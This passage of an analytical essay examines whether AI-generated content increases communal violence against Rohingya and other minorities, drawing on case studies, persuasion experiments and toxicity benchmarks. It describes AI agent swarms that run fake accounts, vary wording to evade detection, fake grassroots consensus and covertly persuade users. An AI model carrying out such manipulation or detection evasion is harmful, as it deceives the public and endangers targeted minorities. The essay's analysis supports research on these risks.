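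AI tools can also fake a trusted speaker, such as a newsreader, though a fake newsreader lacks the standing of a monk whom people have known for years. Before Bangladesh's election of January 2024, a pro-government news site posted a video in which an AI-generated newsreader accused American diplomats of interfering. According to Ingram, in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, the tool behind the video costs as little as $24 a month, though it is unclear whether the video influenced anybody.

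Reaching people became far cheaper in Myanmar shortly before the Mandalay riot. Schissler notes that the price of a SIM card fell from nearly $1,000 in the early 2010s to just over $1 by early 2014. Writing a rumour was no easier in 2014 than in 2001, but people could pass it on to strangers more easily, using a new phone network they had not paid to build.

A cheap internet connection doesn't provide an audience, and Myanmar's army spent several years building one. Finding an audience was easier in a small Bangladeshi town, because a crowd needs only a few hundred people who live near one another, and a shop screen on market day could reach them.

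Outsiders can rarely see how many people read a post. Human Rights Myanmar tried for months to measure whether the platforms' software promotes hatred, but gave up because the companies release too little data (*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, 2026). Posts are much easier to count than readers, which may be one reason people worry so much about the number of posts.

### Attackers and police

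Everywhere the volunteers went, people told them that somebody had planned the violence and that strangers had taken part. A young man from near Meiktila said strangers arrived in three vehicles with a map and burned only Muslim houses. In Mandalay, a youth worker overheard rioters asking each other for directions, according to Coconuts. Vehicles cost money, and men who burn houses risk prison or injury, while few people who share a post take such risks. But residents have a motive to blame outsiders for what their neighbours did, and the people in Kirkham's study admitted that some locals had joined in.

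In Mandalay, a famous monk repeated a rumour and a group of armed men attacked, but no crowd joined them. Lipes reports Justice Trust's finding that residents refused to take part, which left the attackers exposed and limited the damage. The rioters also tried and failed to recruit monks at two monasteries. Two people died, compared with at least 44 in Meiktila the year before.

Justice Trust's conclusion that hate speech leads to murder only through armed groups with money and training is too strong as a general rule. The crowd that killed Wahiduzzaman Shamim in Debhata gathered after live broadcasts on Facebook, and there is no sign that anyone had trained it.

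Official tolerance is different, because someone who writes a post usually can't obtain it. Accounts differ on how the police in Mandalay responded. Justice Trust's witnesses said riot police watched the violence without acting, whereas The Diplomat praised a quick response. Both could be right if the police stood by at first and made their arrests later. One resident told Kirkham's volunteers that he had called the police while men were destroying a car outside his house, and that the police dismissed his call because nobody was getting hurt.

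Mercy Corps (2014) found that Myanmar's police lacked the capacity and the culture to respond quickly and impartially. If so, attackers in those years could often count on the police to fail without having to arrange it. Police failure was common, but it still mattered, because better policing could have prevented attacks whatever people posted.

Kirkham's volunteers visited three townships in Shwebo, a district north-west of Mandalay. Two had suffered communal violence, while the third had avoided it even though people there described the same kinds of provocation and incitement. Its Buddhist and Muslim leaders had formed joint teams to check rumours, and the local branch of the nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha had agreed to warn them by telephone. A monk recalled that he and others had persuaded a crowd of 1,000 to go home by promising that whoever had damaged their pagoda would be punished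 under the law.

So similar content led to different outcomes. This is only one success, and the volunteers spoke to 22 people in the whole district, some of whom were describing their own good work. But evidence from a place where the attack did not happen is rare, and the difference there seems to have been whether a crowd could form.

### A model with invented numbers

In a simple model of when extra content would matter, the expected number of attacks is the number of posts multiplied by three probabilities: that a post reaches a local audience already primed for violence, that this audience mobilises, and that the authorities fail to stop the attack.

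Suppose people write 10,000 hateful posts about a minority in a month. One post in 1,000 reaches a primed audience, one such audience in 50 mobilises, and the authorities fail half the time. This gives

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 0.1

or about one attack every ten months. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Posts | Chance of reach | Chance of mobilisation | Chance authorities fail | Expected attacks |
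|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/50 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| Ten times the posts, each with the same chance of reach | 100,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/50 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| Ten times the posts, but local attention is already full | 100,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/50 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| Audiences twice as likely to mobilise | 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/25 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Authorities fail half as often | 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/50 | 1/4 | 0.05 |

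Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so the smallest fraction, 1/1,000, isn't the bottleneck just because it is small. The numbers differ in how far they can rise. The authorities already fail half the time, so if they never stopped anything there would be only twice as many attacks. The number of posts can rise almost without limit, but people in a town can read only so many in a day, and beyond that point they can read a new post only in place of another.

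If adding posts doesn't lower each one's chance of reaching people, a language model that writes 90,000 more could make violence far more common. That condition may hold for private messages, such as the chain warnings of September 2017, because each one goes to an inbox and doesn't have to compete for a place in a feed. It may also hold for posts about a minority that nobody has written much about yet.

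If readers have no attention to spare, extra posts add nothing by volume alone, but more effective ones could still do harm. Suppose people read ten posts whether 10,000 or 100,000 are written. If those ten are the most effective of 100,000 instead of 10,000, they might double the chance of mobilisation, and attacks would rise to 0.2. If mobilisation is what limits attacks, a model matters only as far as it can persuade people to act or help somebody organise them.

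General abuse of the Rohingya in 2017 seems to have already taken up all the attention people would give it. Accusations of blasphemy in Bangladesh are much rarer, and a new one in a new town gets everybody's attention. A language model could write more of them, but the effort of making one can't be what kept the number down, because forging a screenshot was already quick and easy. Perhaps few people want to start a riot, or most accusations come to nothing, and cutting the work from ten minutes to ten seconds would change neither.

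The model leaves out how its parts affect one another. A post by a famous monk reaches more people and is also more likely to influence them. Years of hostile posts can make an indifferent audience receptive to incitement, so a sustained campaign may do most of its damage long before the month in which anyone counts the posts.

### The case that demand and distribution are the limits

Researchers have had a similar debate about misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already easy to make, and most of them go unnoticed. There is no sign that many people want such stories and can't find them. People who do want them will accept any story that supports the narrative they favor.

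Their evidence is that the average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group sees a lot. Members of this group tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, but they have no special access to misinformation. Belief in conspiracy theories also varies between countries, although people everywhere can find the same theories online.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on distribution. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), discusses an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The image was poor, with fence bars that merged into one another. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue tick, which made it look like a news organisation, and because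 verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examines 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half had no deceptive purpose. For each of the other 39, it estimates that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. It also cites a count from Bangladesh in which "cheap fakes", such as crudely edited or mislabelled videos, were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) likewise concludes that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not occur.

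What happened in Ramu and Cumilla fits this view well. The evidence from elections carries over less easily. A campaign has to move a great many voters to swing an election, so it is reassuring if only a small group of partisans reads the false stories, but a small group is enough to form a mob. About 200 to 250 people came to the hospital in Debhata, and the most committed readers of hateful posts may be the ones who would turn up. But those readers probably already have all the hateful posts they want.

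Both groups of sceptics also limit their claims. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that they rely mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Myanmar in 2017, where Facebook was the only part of the internet most people used, was very different from those countries. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best where rival parties can reach voters equally well, so that people already get all the misinformation they want. In Myanmar, the army could reach far more people than the Rohingya could.

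*Generative Propaganda* (2025) also disputes the emphasis on cost and distribution. It identifies social context as a key limit on whether AI-made content resonates or spreads. The Shwebo case supports this, because the provocations reached people in all three townships and the difference seems to have been in how they responded.

### The case that cheap, varied text changes the scale

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, expect language models to change who runs propaganda campaigns, how they run them and what they write. Smaller groups could take part because writing would cost less. Outsiders could write convincingly for people whose language or culture they don't know well. And because a model can word the same message differently every time, campaigns would no longer need to post identical text on many accounts,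 which is one of the most common ways they are detected. Goldstein and colleagues call their assessment speculative.

Nearly all of the perpetrators in Myanmar and Bangladesh were local, so they did not need help with the language. A foreign government that wanted to stir up trouble in Rakhine might have needed it, but there is no evidence that one tried.

Varying the wording of its posts would have done little to help Myanmar's army avoid detection in 2017. Its pages reposted identical material without being stopped until August 2018, and repeated text looked normal because ordinary users also copied and pasted rumours. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar later linked the pages partly through records of who ran them, and different wording would not have hidden those records.

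Moderation may have changed this. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 Facebook posts serious enough for international law to allow or require their restriction. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, though it can't tell whether Facebook or the users removed them. More than a third were still up a month later. If a platform deletes half of what a campaign posts, the campaign has to write twice as much to keep the same amount online and avoid wording that triggers the filters, and a language model would help with both.

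So content can become scarce when moderators do their job and remove it. This is the best support for the second premise. When moderators delete almost nothing, as in Myanmar in 2017, people spreading a rumour don't need new versions of it because the first one stays up.

The Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) argues more broadly that content now costs almost nothing to produce and that there are more places to publish it. The new platforms would weaken the sceptics' argument if they brought new readers, but not if the same people split the same hours between more apps, because their attention would be as limited as before.

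The two camps agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Goldstein and colleagues list four things a propagandist needs. Only two concern the language model, and the others are a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to produce. The two camps disagree mainly about whether distribution will remain a separate and expensive step.

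### When the AI also runs the accounts

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that generative AI did nothing to reduce the cost of getting misinformation into people's feeds. They had in mind a person who asks a model for a text and then has to find readers for it. But an AI agent, a system that can plan, remember and act online by itself, can also open accounts, post every day, answer comments and track which posts people like.

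Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a swarm as a group of such agents that work towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content. Each agent keeps a lasting identity and a memory. The agents adapt to how people respond and need little human supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Africa, distinguishes swarms from sets of fake personas that people still direct, even if AI writes the posts.

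Much of the work of building an audience is writing, so generating content and distributing it overlap here. An account gains followers by posting things they enjoy, and gains their trust by replying to them, agreeing with them and remembering what they said. When people did this writing, they had to be paid, as the army's 700 staff were. If agents do it, the cost of reaching people falls along with the cost of text. Agents can also like one another's posts, which can cause ranking software to show the posts to more people and can make an opinion look popular.

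In the model, the number of posts and the chance of reach can therefore rise together. Suppose AI-run accounts publish ten times as many posts, and each post is twice as likely to reach a primed audience because the accounts have built up followings there. Expected attacks would rise from 0.1 to 2. Attention is still limited, so this rise could not last long in a single town, but the accounts could work in many towns at once.

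To distribute posts, a network needs more than text: it needs phone numbers, internet connections that don't all lead back to one building, and accounts that survive the platform's checks. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging what each post says, though they expect swarms to learn to imitate real grassroots movements.

Human-run networks also have a mixed record. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large covert campaign on Twitter, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human staff, who are slow and expensive and can test only a few messages. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same campaign as evidence that people exaggerate what disinformation can do. The results fit both explanations,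 since nobody has repeated the campaign with better staff.

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional. One is that agents could work at the edges of social networks, where protests and other collective action often begin. Agents could therefore help gather a mob as well as spread the rumour. An agent could write to 200 men separately and tell each that the others were going. But the men would have to trust an account whose owner nobody in town had met. Even the rioters who went to Mandalay's monasteries in person could not recruit any monks.

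Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in 2023 that chatbots might one day befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which leaves an important gap in their argument about demand. A chatbot that befriends someone and writes to them every day might create a demand for hatred that was not there before, and evidence about what people already look for can't rule that out.

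AI-run accounts would have been most useful to someone who wanted to copy the Myanmar army's operation but lacked its personnel. The attack in Ramu began with one forged screenshot and needed no network of accounts.

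## What can AI-generated content add to such violence?

The third premise of the argument is that models give people added capability. AI-run accounts might one day replace an army's propaganda staff, but that possibility isn't enough to establish the premise. The attacks in Mandalay and Ramu provide no evidence about it, because nobody involved had AI tools. Two later attacks on Rohingya refugees, in Malaysia and Indonesia, are more useful because both happened during online campaigns that reportedly used AI-made pictures or video. Researchers have also tested how well models persuade people.

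### The petrol bombs in Johor

At about 1.30 am on 13 October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Kulai Besar, in the Malaysian state of Johor. The state's police chief said the same day that the attack might have been revenge for two viral video clips, according to AsiaOne's *Molotov cocktail attack on Johor Rohingya settlement linked to provocative viral clip* (2026). The clips showed Rohingya youths challenging people to a street fight in the area and claiming that Malays, the country's largest ethnic group, did not dare to enter it.

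Police at first reported small fires along some fences and no injuries, but the fire destroyed a house, according to AsiaOne's *4 men claim trial over Molotov cocktail attack on Rohingya settlement* (2026). Police arrested 15 people, including a 16-year-old. Prosecutors charged four men with arson, and all four pleaded not guilty.

The link to AI comes mainly from what else was online at the time. In the New Mandala commentary *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), Ashley Kinseth writes that the two clips went viral on Facebook during a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos spread by bots and fake accounts. Neither Kinseth nor the police said that the clips themselves were AI-made, and the police did not say who had made them or posted them first.

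There is some evidence that the clips were fake. A Rohingya man in his thirties told police that strangers had used his photograph without his consent to make them. Someone could have done this with software that animates a still picture, or with an ordinary video editor, by laying a recorded voice over the photograph or attaching the photograph to footage of other people. The man also had a strong reason to deny involvement, whether or not he was telling the truth.

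Someone filming a real quarrel on a phone could have produced similar footage. The Star's *Rohingya man arrested over viral provocation video* (2023) reports that in May 2023 police arrested a 23-year-old Rohingya man over a viral video of an argument with a local resident, also in Kulai Besar. Nothing connects that video to the clips of 2026.

The police said they based their view of the motive on initial investigations. They did not say whether a suspect had mentioned the clips, whether officers had found them on somebody's phone, or whether officers had only noticed the timing. The clips were about Kulai and the attackers went to Kulai, which supports the police theory because general hostility to the Rohingya would not explain the location so well. But the clips taunted Malays, and two of the four accused have Chinese names, so if the charges are right, wounded Malay pride can't have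 been everybody's motive.

The clips may well have triggered the attack, but the evidence that AI made them is weaker. If AI was involved, the most likely tool is a video generator. A language model could have written the taunts, but a person probably wouldn't have needed help writing them.

### The campaign in Malaysia

The wider campaign included AI-made material, but it is much less clear how much. MalaysiaNow's *From Myanmar to Aceh, and now Malaysia* (2026) reported in September that bots and fake accounts had spread hundreds of AI-generated videos, but gave no source for the number. A month earlier, MalaysiaNow (2026) described much of the campaign as deceptive, especially on TikTok.

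Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP examined individual posts for The Standard's *Rohingya targeted by resurgence of hateful disinfo in Malaysia*. One post, from a supposed activist group called "Rohingya Malaysia", claimed that there was a call to hand a Malaysian town over to refugees. It drew thousands of interactions. AFP found that the post was AI-generated and that the group did not exist. The article doesn't specify whether AI generated text, an image or both.

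The other falsehoods AFP describes seem to have been made without AI, or at least AFP did not find any. Dozens of posts used invented news reports to claim that marriages between Malays and Rohingya had produced two million babies. Another falsehood was a screenshot of an Instagram post in which a man in robes kicked somebody in traditional Malaysian dress. AFP traced the account to an owner in the United States, who denied posting it. The forger in Ramu had used much the same method 14 years earlier.

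People spread lies about the Rohingya for years without AI. Global Voices' *From statelessness to digital voicelessness* (2025) collects more than 20 fact-checks that Indian organisations published between 2017 and 2025. Many of the posts they checked used doctored pictures, or real ones with misleading captions.

Hostility in Malaysia rose sharply in late May 2026, after posts accused Rohingya of dumping waste from cattle slaughtered for Eid al-Adha. A petition to remove them from the country collected several hundred thousand signatures before it was taken down. Rohingya Vision's *borders dont stop genocidal propaganda transnational hate campaign against the rohingya* attributes the hostility to AI-generated photographs and deepfake clips that made refugees look demanding and aggressive. JURIST's *Amnesty International criticizes detainment of Rohingya refugees by Malaysian authorities*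 (2026) also cites AI-generated posts and altered videos as a cause of the change in public opinion. Both accounts are plausible, but neither separates the effect of the AI material from that of the cattle story, which people could picture happening in their own street.

Other explanations apply whether or not people used AI to make the posts. Ahmad (2026), in *Experts*, cites observers who blame profit-driven algorithms. One of them, the human rights researcher Khoo Ying Hooi, also thinks parties are using refugees to prove their nationalism before a general election.

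Some of the most hostile videos are recordings of real events. Vigilantes in Malaysia follow Rohingya refugees to mosques, night markets and roadside stalls, insult them and post the footage. MalaysiaNow's *Stop the lawlessness now, police urged, as report filed against vigilantes* (2026) reports that their victims have included young children, and that a member of parliament expressed sympathy for the vigilantes and blamed weak law enforcement. These videos show viewers that people who harass refugees can show their own faces online and apparently go unpunished. A generated clip of an aggressive refugee may anger viewers, but it can't reassure them in the same way that the police won't act.

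AI may make more difference to people who post about refugees for money than to people who post out of hatred. Victoire Rio, who studied the clickbait sites in Myanmar, examined some of the accounts behind the Malaysian posts and found that many had a history of earning money from Facebook. Suppose a post about refugees brings in 20 cents on average. If it costs a dollar to make, nobody will make it for profit, but if a model can make it for one cent, publishing thousands is profitable. Somebody who hates the Rohingya may write for nothing, so cheaper content changes much less for them.

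### The eviction in Banda Aceh

The claim that AI content helped to cause an attack has more authoritative backing in Indonesia. On 27 December 2023, hundreds of students stormed a hall in Banda Aceh, the capital of Aceh province, where 137 Rohingya refugees were sheltering. They kicked the refugees' belongings, forced the refugees onto trucks and took them to a government office to demand their deportation.

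UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, said the attack resulted from "a coordinated online campaign" of false information and hate speech. The campaign used AI-generated images and bot accounts, as New Mandala also reports, so the AI tool UNHCR had in mind was an image generator. A language model might have written the bots' posts, but bots can repost fixed text without one, and did so long before ChatGPT.

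UNHCR's representative in Indonesia, Ann Maymann, told The Guardian that professionals had made the content, and that it didn't come from "a fisherman's hut on a beach in Aceh" (MalaysiaNow quotes the interview). If that is right, the people behind the campaign had money or skills and could probably have produced effective pictures without AI. A similar campaign by amateurs would be the most useful comparison for judging what AI adds, but the Indonesian case doesn't provide one.

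In its statement, UNHCR also did not identify any image that the students had seen. The agency was working with the refugees and was well placed to observe the campaign, but the students may have had other reasons to act. More than 1,100 Rohingya had landed in Indonesia in November and December. An election was weeks away, and the day before the attack Prabowo Subianto, a leading candidate for president, had said the government should look after its own poor before the refugees. One student complained that the Rohingya had come uninvited.

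No one needed AI to gather the crowd either. The students came from several universities and belonged to an organisation that could already call them out. Police officers then helped lead the refugees to the trucks. Fake images could have made the eviction more popular and might have given the organisers the idea, but the later stages relied on people who knew one another.

### Myanmar and Bangladesh since the arrival of AI tools

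In August 2026 a Facebook page in Myanmar posted a fabricated video that presented the Rohingya as part of a plot to seize Arakan, the older name for Rakhine. The page alleged that Bangladesh's government had devised the plot with armed Islamic extremists. The Burma Human Rights Network recorded the video in its monthly monitoring, according to New Mandala. New Mandala calls the video fabricated but does not say that AI made it, and the word could also describe old footage edited together under a false narration. No attack has been traced to the video.

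No well-documented attack in Bangladesh was triggered by an AI-made post, and none of the accusations described earlier is known to have involved AI. Nobody has established who wrote the posts behind the attacks in Sunamganj and Netrokona in June 2026, so AI can't be ruled out there. Bangladeshis have the tools to make such posts. In the summer of 2025, Dismislab found dozens of AI-generated campaign videos for the coming election, which together had millions of views.

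One reason forgers have not needed AI may be that a blasphemy accusation depends on tying an insult to a named person. A message from the accused person's own account does this better than a polished video from a stranger's account. A fake recording of the person's voice could also do this, and it would be harder to disprove than a doctored screenshot. That would add to what forgers can do, but it would come from a voice generator rather than a language model.

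When sources on these events name a type of AI content, it is nearly always pictures or video, partly because investigators can detect these more easily than text. A generated picture may show a hand with six fingers, but a generated caption looks like any other caption. Language models could have written many of the posts in Malaysia without anybody noticing, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that they played no part.

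It matters which tool people use, because rumours were always easy to write, but showing a minority planning violence took actors, a staged crime or footage of a real quarrel. Video generators could make these unnecessary. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini now make images as well as text, so the concern applies partly to general-purpose models, but a test that only asks a chatbot to write a post would miss this risk.

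### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can at least compare AI with skilled people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The AI was also nearly three times as effective at raising real donations as professional canvassers, whose job is to persuade strangers to give to a cause.

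The comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues is the strongest evidence for the third premise because it tests a model against people whom a campaign would have to pay. Many studies of AI persuasion compare a model's message with no message, which shows that the model can persuade but not that it adds anything to what human persuaders can do. Almost any village agitator can get access to a chatbot, including the many who cannot hire a champion debater.

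However, much of a model's advantage may depend on conversation. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words from the same model. The Mandalay rumour and the chain messages of 2017 were fixed messages. The study also found that changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but inaccuracy would not deter someone spreading a rumour.

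A conversation can persuade people only if they agree to have it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

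The difference suggests that befriending people online and dropping occasional hints is a poor way to create a demand for hatred. But the covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and most people probably don't chat about it often. An agent that raised its subject every day might do better, though people might also notice and stop replying. Opinions about economic policy may also be easier or harder to change than feelings about neighbours.

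The open conversation had a large effect, but it is an awkward model for incitement. It would be like a stranger openly telling a man that he wants to change the man's mind about the Muslims next door. Some people would listen, particularly if they already half agreed. Many others would not start the conversation, and an experiment that gives every participant a chatbot doesn't measure how many.

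Conspiracy theories are closer to the rumours that preceded the attacks. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs.

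That reversal would help only if the correction arrived in time, and in Debhata there was only a day. People have longer to check a rumour that builds over weeks, and they could now use a chatbot to help answer it.

### How convincing is AI-written propaganda?

Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse found in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) that a few examples were enough to make GPT-3, an early language model, continue in the style of different extremist communities. This was a demonstration by specialists, and they did not measure how readers reacted.

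In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (2024), Stephane Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz surveyed academics who had published research on extremism, showing them a mixture of real extremist texts and imitations by a language model. Even these experts often mistook the imitations for real texts, so an ordinary member of an extremist forum probably couldn't tell the difference either.

But authentic text isn't necessarily persuasive. Much real extremist writing is rambling and full of private jargon, and a model that copies it perfectly will ramble too. Writing style also wasn't what moved the crowd in Ramu, so the study is more relevant to someone who wants to fill a forum with fake members than to someone who wants to incite a mob.

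In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and four colleagues compared articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran with articles GPT-3 wrote to make the same points. More than 8,000 Americans took part. About 24 per cent of those who read nothing agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original articles and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's. When a person improved the instructions or picked the best articles, GPT-3's versions were about as persuasive as the originals or more so.

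GPT-3 is now six years old, and the models that beat champion debaters in 2026 write far better. The comparison with human propaganda remains useful because the original articles nearly doubled agreement without any help from AI. A model that only matches them saves its user money and time but doesn't make each article more dangerous.

Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia that began using a language model to produce its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. So AI added to the site's capability, mainly in volume and breadth, which helps most where hostile posts are still scarce.

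### From changing a mind to joining a mob

Even the best of these results is weak evidence about violence. Giving to a cause is legal, people approve of it, and someone who has just talked to a persuasive chatbot can do it alone, within a minute, for a small sum. To join a mob, a person has to find one, risk injury or prison, and overcome any moral objections to burning a family's house.

People often fail to act even on intentions much milder than violence. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, on subjects such as health. On average, a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Most of the AI experiments measure opinions, which are further from behaviour than intentions are.

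AI is not necessarily less effective at inciting violence than at changing opinions, because an average can hide the effect on the few people who might join a mob. Suppose that one man in 400 would join a crowd like the one in Debhata, and that a very effective post raises this to one in 200. In a district with 100,000 men, the crowd would grow from 250 to 500.

Now suppose researchers test the post on 3,160 men, as many people as Velez and colleagues recruited, and show it to half of them. Even if they could find out who would join a mob, they should expect about four such men in the group that did not see the post and eight in the group that did. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The average opinion in the two groups might be almost identical, and the researchers would report that the post had little effect.

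Whether a crowd riots also depends on how its members influence one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, then the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

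Granovetter then changed one person: the one who needed a single other rioter before joining now needs two. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of the square before each riot would find two practically identical groups.

In this model, slightly lowering the right person's threshold for joining in can turn one broken window into a riot, even if greatly lowering the thresholds of the other 98 people would have no effect. Persuasion experiments measure a message's average effect. Predicting a riot would require knowing how thresholds are distributed and whom the message reaches, which nobody knows about any real town. Real thresholds also depend on who else is there. A man might wait for 20 strangers to join in before he does, but only one person if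 that person is his older brother.

Messages can change behaviour without changing what people believe. For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities in Rwanda listen to a radio soap opera about reconciliation for a year, while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation programme did little to change listeners' own beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people considered acceptable and some of their behaviour.

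Paluck's programme was meant to reduce conflict, but the same process could presumably also promote it. If bots posing as locals fill a feed with demands to expel refugees, a reader may conclude that everybody in town wants the refugees gone, even if his own opinion doesn't change. An experiment that measured only his own opinion would then record no effect. Language models would be well suited to creating this impression because they can give each fake neighbour a different voice. That is a better reason to worry about AI-written posts than the quality of any single post, although the fake neighbours would have to fool people who know their real neighbours.

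### Bangla and Burmese

Nearly all the research on AI persuasion has been done in English, or at least with people in rich countries. An agitator in Bangladesh or Myanmar needs a model that can write Bangla or Burmese well enough to pass for a local.

Models already write Bangla competently. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the model scored about 86 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in English and 73 per cent on the company's Bangla translation. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 92 per cent in English and 87 per cent in Bangla on a version of the same exam with professional translations. These scores mostly measure whether a model understands the questions and knows the answers. A model can score well and still write textbook Bangla that would sound odd in a Facebook post from a market town.

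Less evidence has been published about Burmese, which neither exam included. Language models break text into short pieces called tokens, and in 2023 the data scientist Yennie Jun found that OpenAI's software needed about ten times as many tokens for a typical Burmese sentence as for its English equivalent. That made Burmese slower and more expensive to generate at the time, but a short post cost so little that ten times the price would not have deterred anyone.

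Research on hateful output in Bangla has mostly looked for prejudice. In *Social Bias in Large Language Models For Bangla* (2024), Jayanta Sadhu, Maneesha Saha and Rifat Shahriyar tested whether models of that time associated traits and roles with Hindus or with Muslims, and found clear signs of religious bias. Such bias could lead a chatbot to insult a user without being asked to. These results are little evidence of whether the same model could write a rumour that Bangladeshis would believe. Safeguards against harmful requests can fail in any language, and have often been weaker in languages with less training data.

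No well-known experiment has asked people in Bangladesh or Myanmar to compare hostile posts by a current model with those by local writers. Such an experiment would be hard to justify because it would show incitement to the people most likely to act on it or suffer from it. Researchers could learn part of the answer by asking readers in Mandalay or Cox's Bazar which posts on a harmless subject, such as whether motorcyclists should wear helmets, sounded as if a neighbour had written them.

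## What do tests of models for incitement measure?

The fourth premise in the case for incitement evaluations is that tests of a model's writing can predict harm. Rude, persuasive and dangerous text are different things, so a test's ability to predict harm depends largely on what it measures. Existing tests measure how abusive a model's text is, how often the model goes along with a harmful request, whether it tries to persuade somebody of something harmful, or how much it changes real people's minds.

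### Toxicity scores

HELM, the 2022 benchmark whose researchers cited Myanmar, used a toxicity score. The test gave a model the opening words of a sentence from a web page, and the model wrote the rest. Perspective, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit, then scored the continuation from 0 to 1. HELM counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic and reported the share of a model's continuations that reached that level.

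Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more dangerous than one that scores 0.6, since the higher score only means that more readers would object to it. The definition also fits incitement badly, because it doesn't cover whether a text could bring people into the street, as the rumours in Mandalay and Ramu did.

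In the hill town from the first section, one post calls valley people cheats and idiots. Another politely reports that three valley men bought petrol this morning and advises parents to keep their children at home on Friday. Perspective would probably give the first post a high score and the second one close to zero, although the second is far more likely to bring out a crowd.

The accusation against the teashop owner in Mandalay had the same form as the petrol rumour. Written plainly, it contains no slur or call to violence, and a newspaper might print the same sentence about a real crime. The words are the same whether the accusation is true or false, so no program can tell which it is without information about what happened in the teashop.

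Researchers noticed some years ago that detectors rely heavily on rude words. For *ToxiGen* (2022), Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,000 hostile and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Nearly all of them avoid slurs and swearing, so developers can use them to train detectors that catch subtler hostility. This helps with generalisations about a group, but much less with a false claim about what one fisherman posted on Facebook.

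HELM's work on disinformation also included a small test that came closer to measuring incitement. Models wrote posts meant to set groups against each other, and people judged whether each post addressed the intended audience, served its purpose and was divisive. Human judging is slow and needs readers who know the audience, which is presumably why most later benchmarks use automatic scorers. Perspective supports neither Bangla nor Burmese, so it can't score posts in the main languages of Bangladesh and Myanmar.

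### Refusal tests

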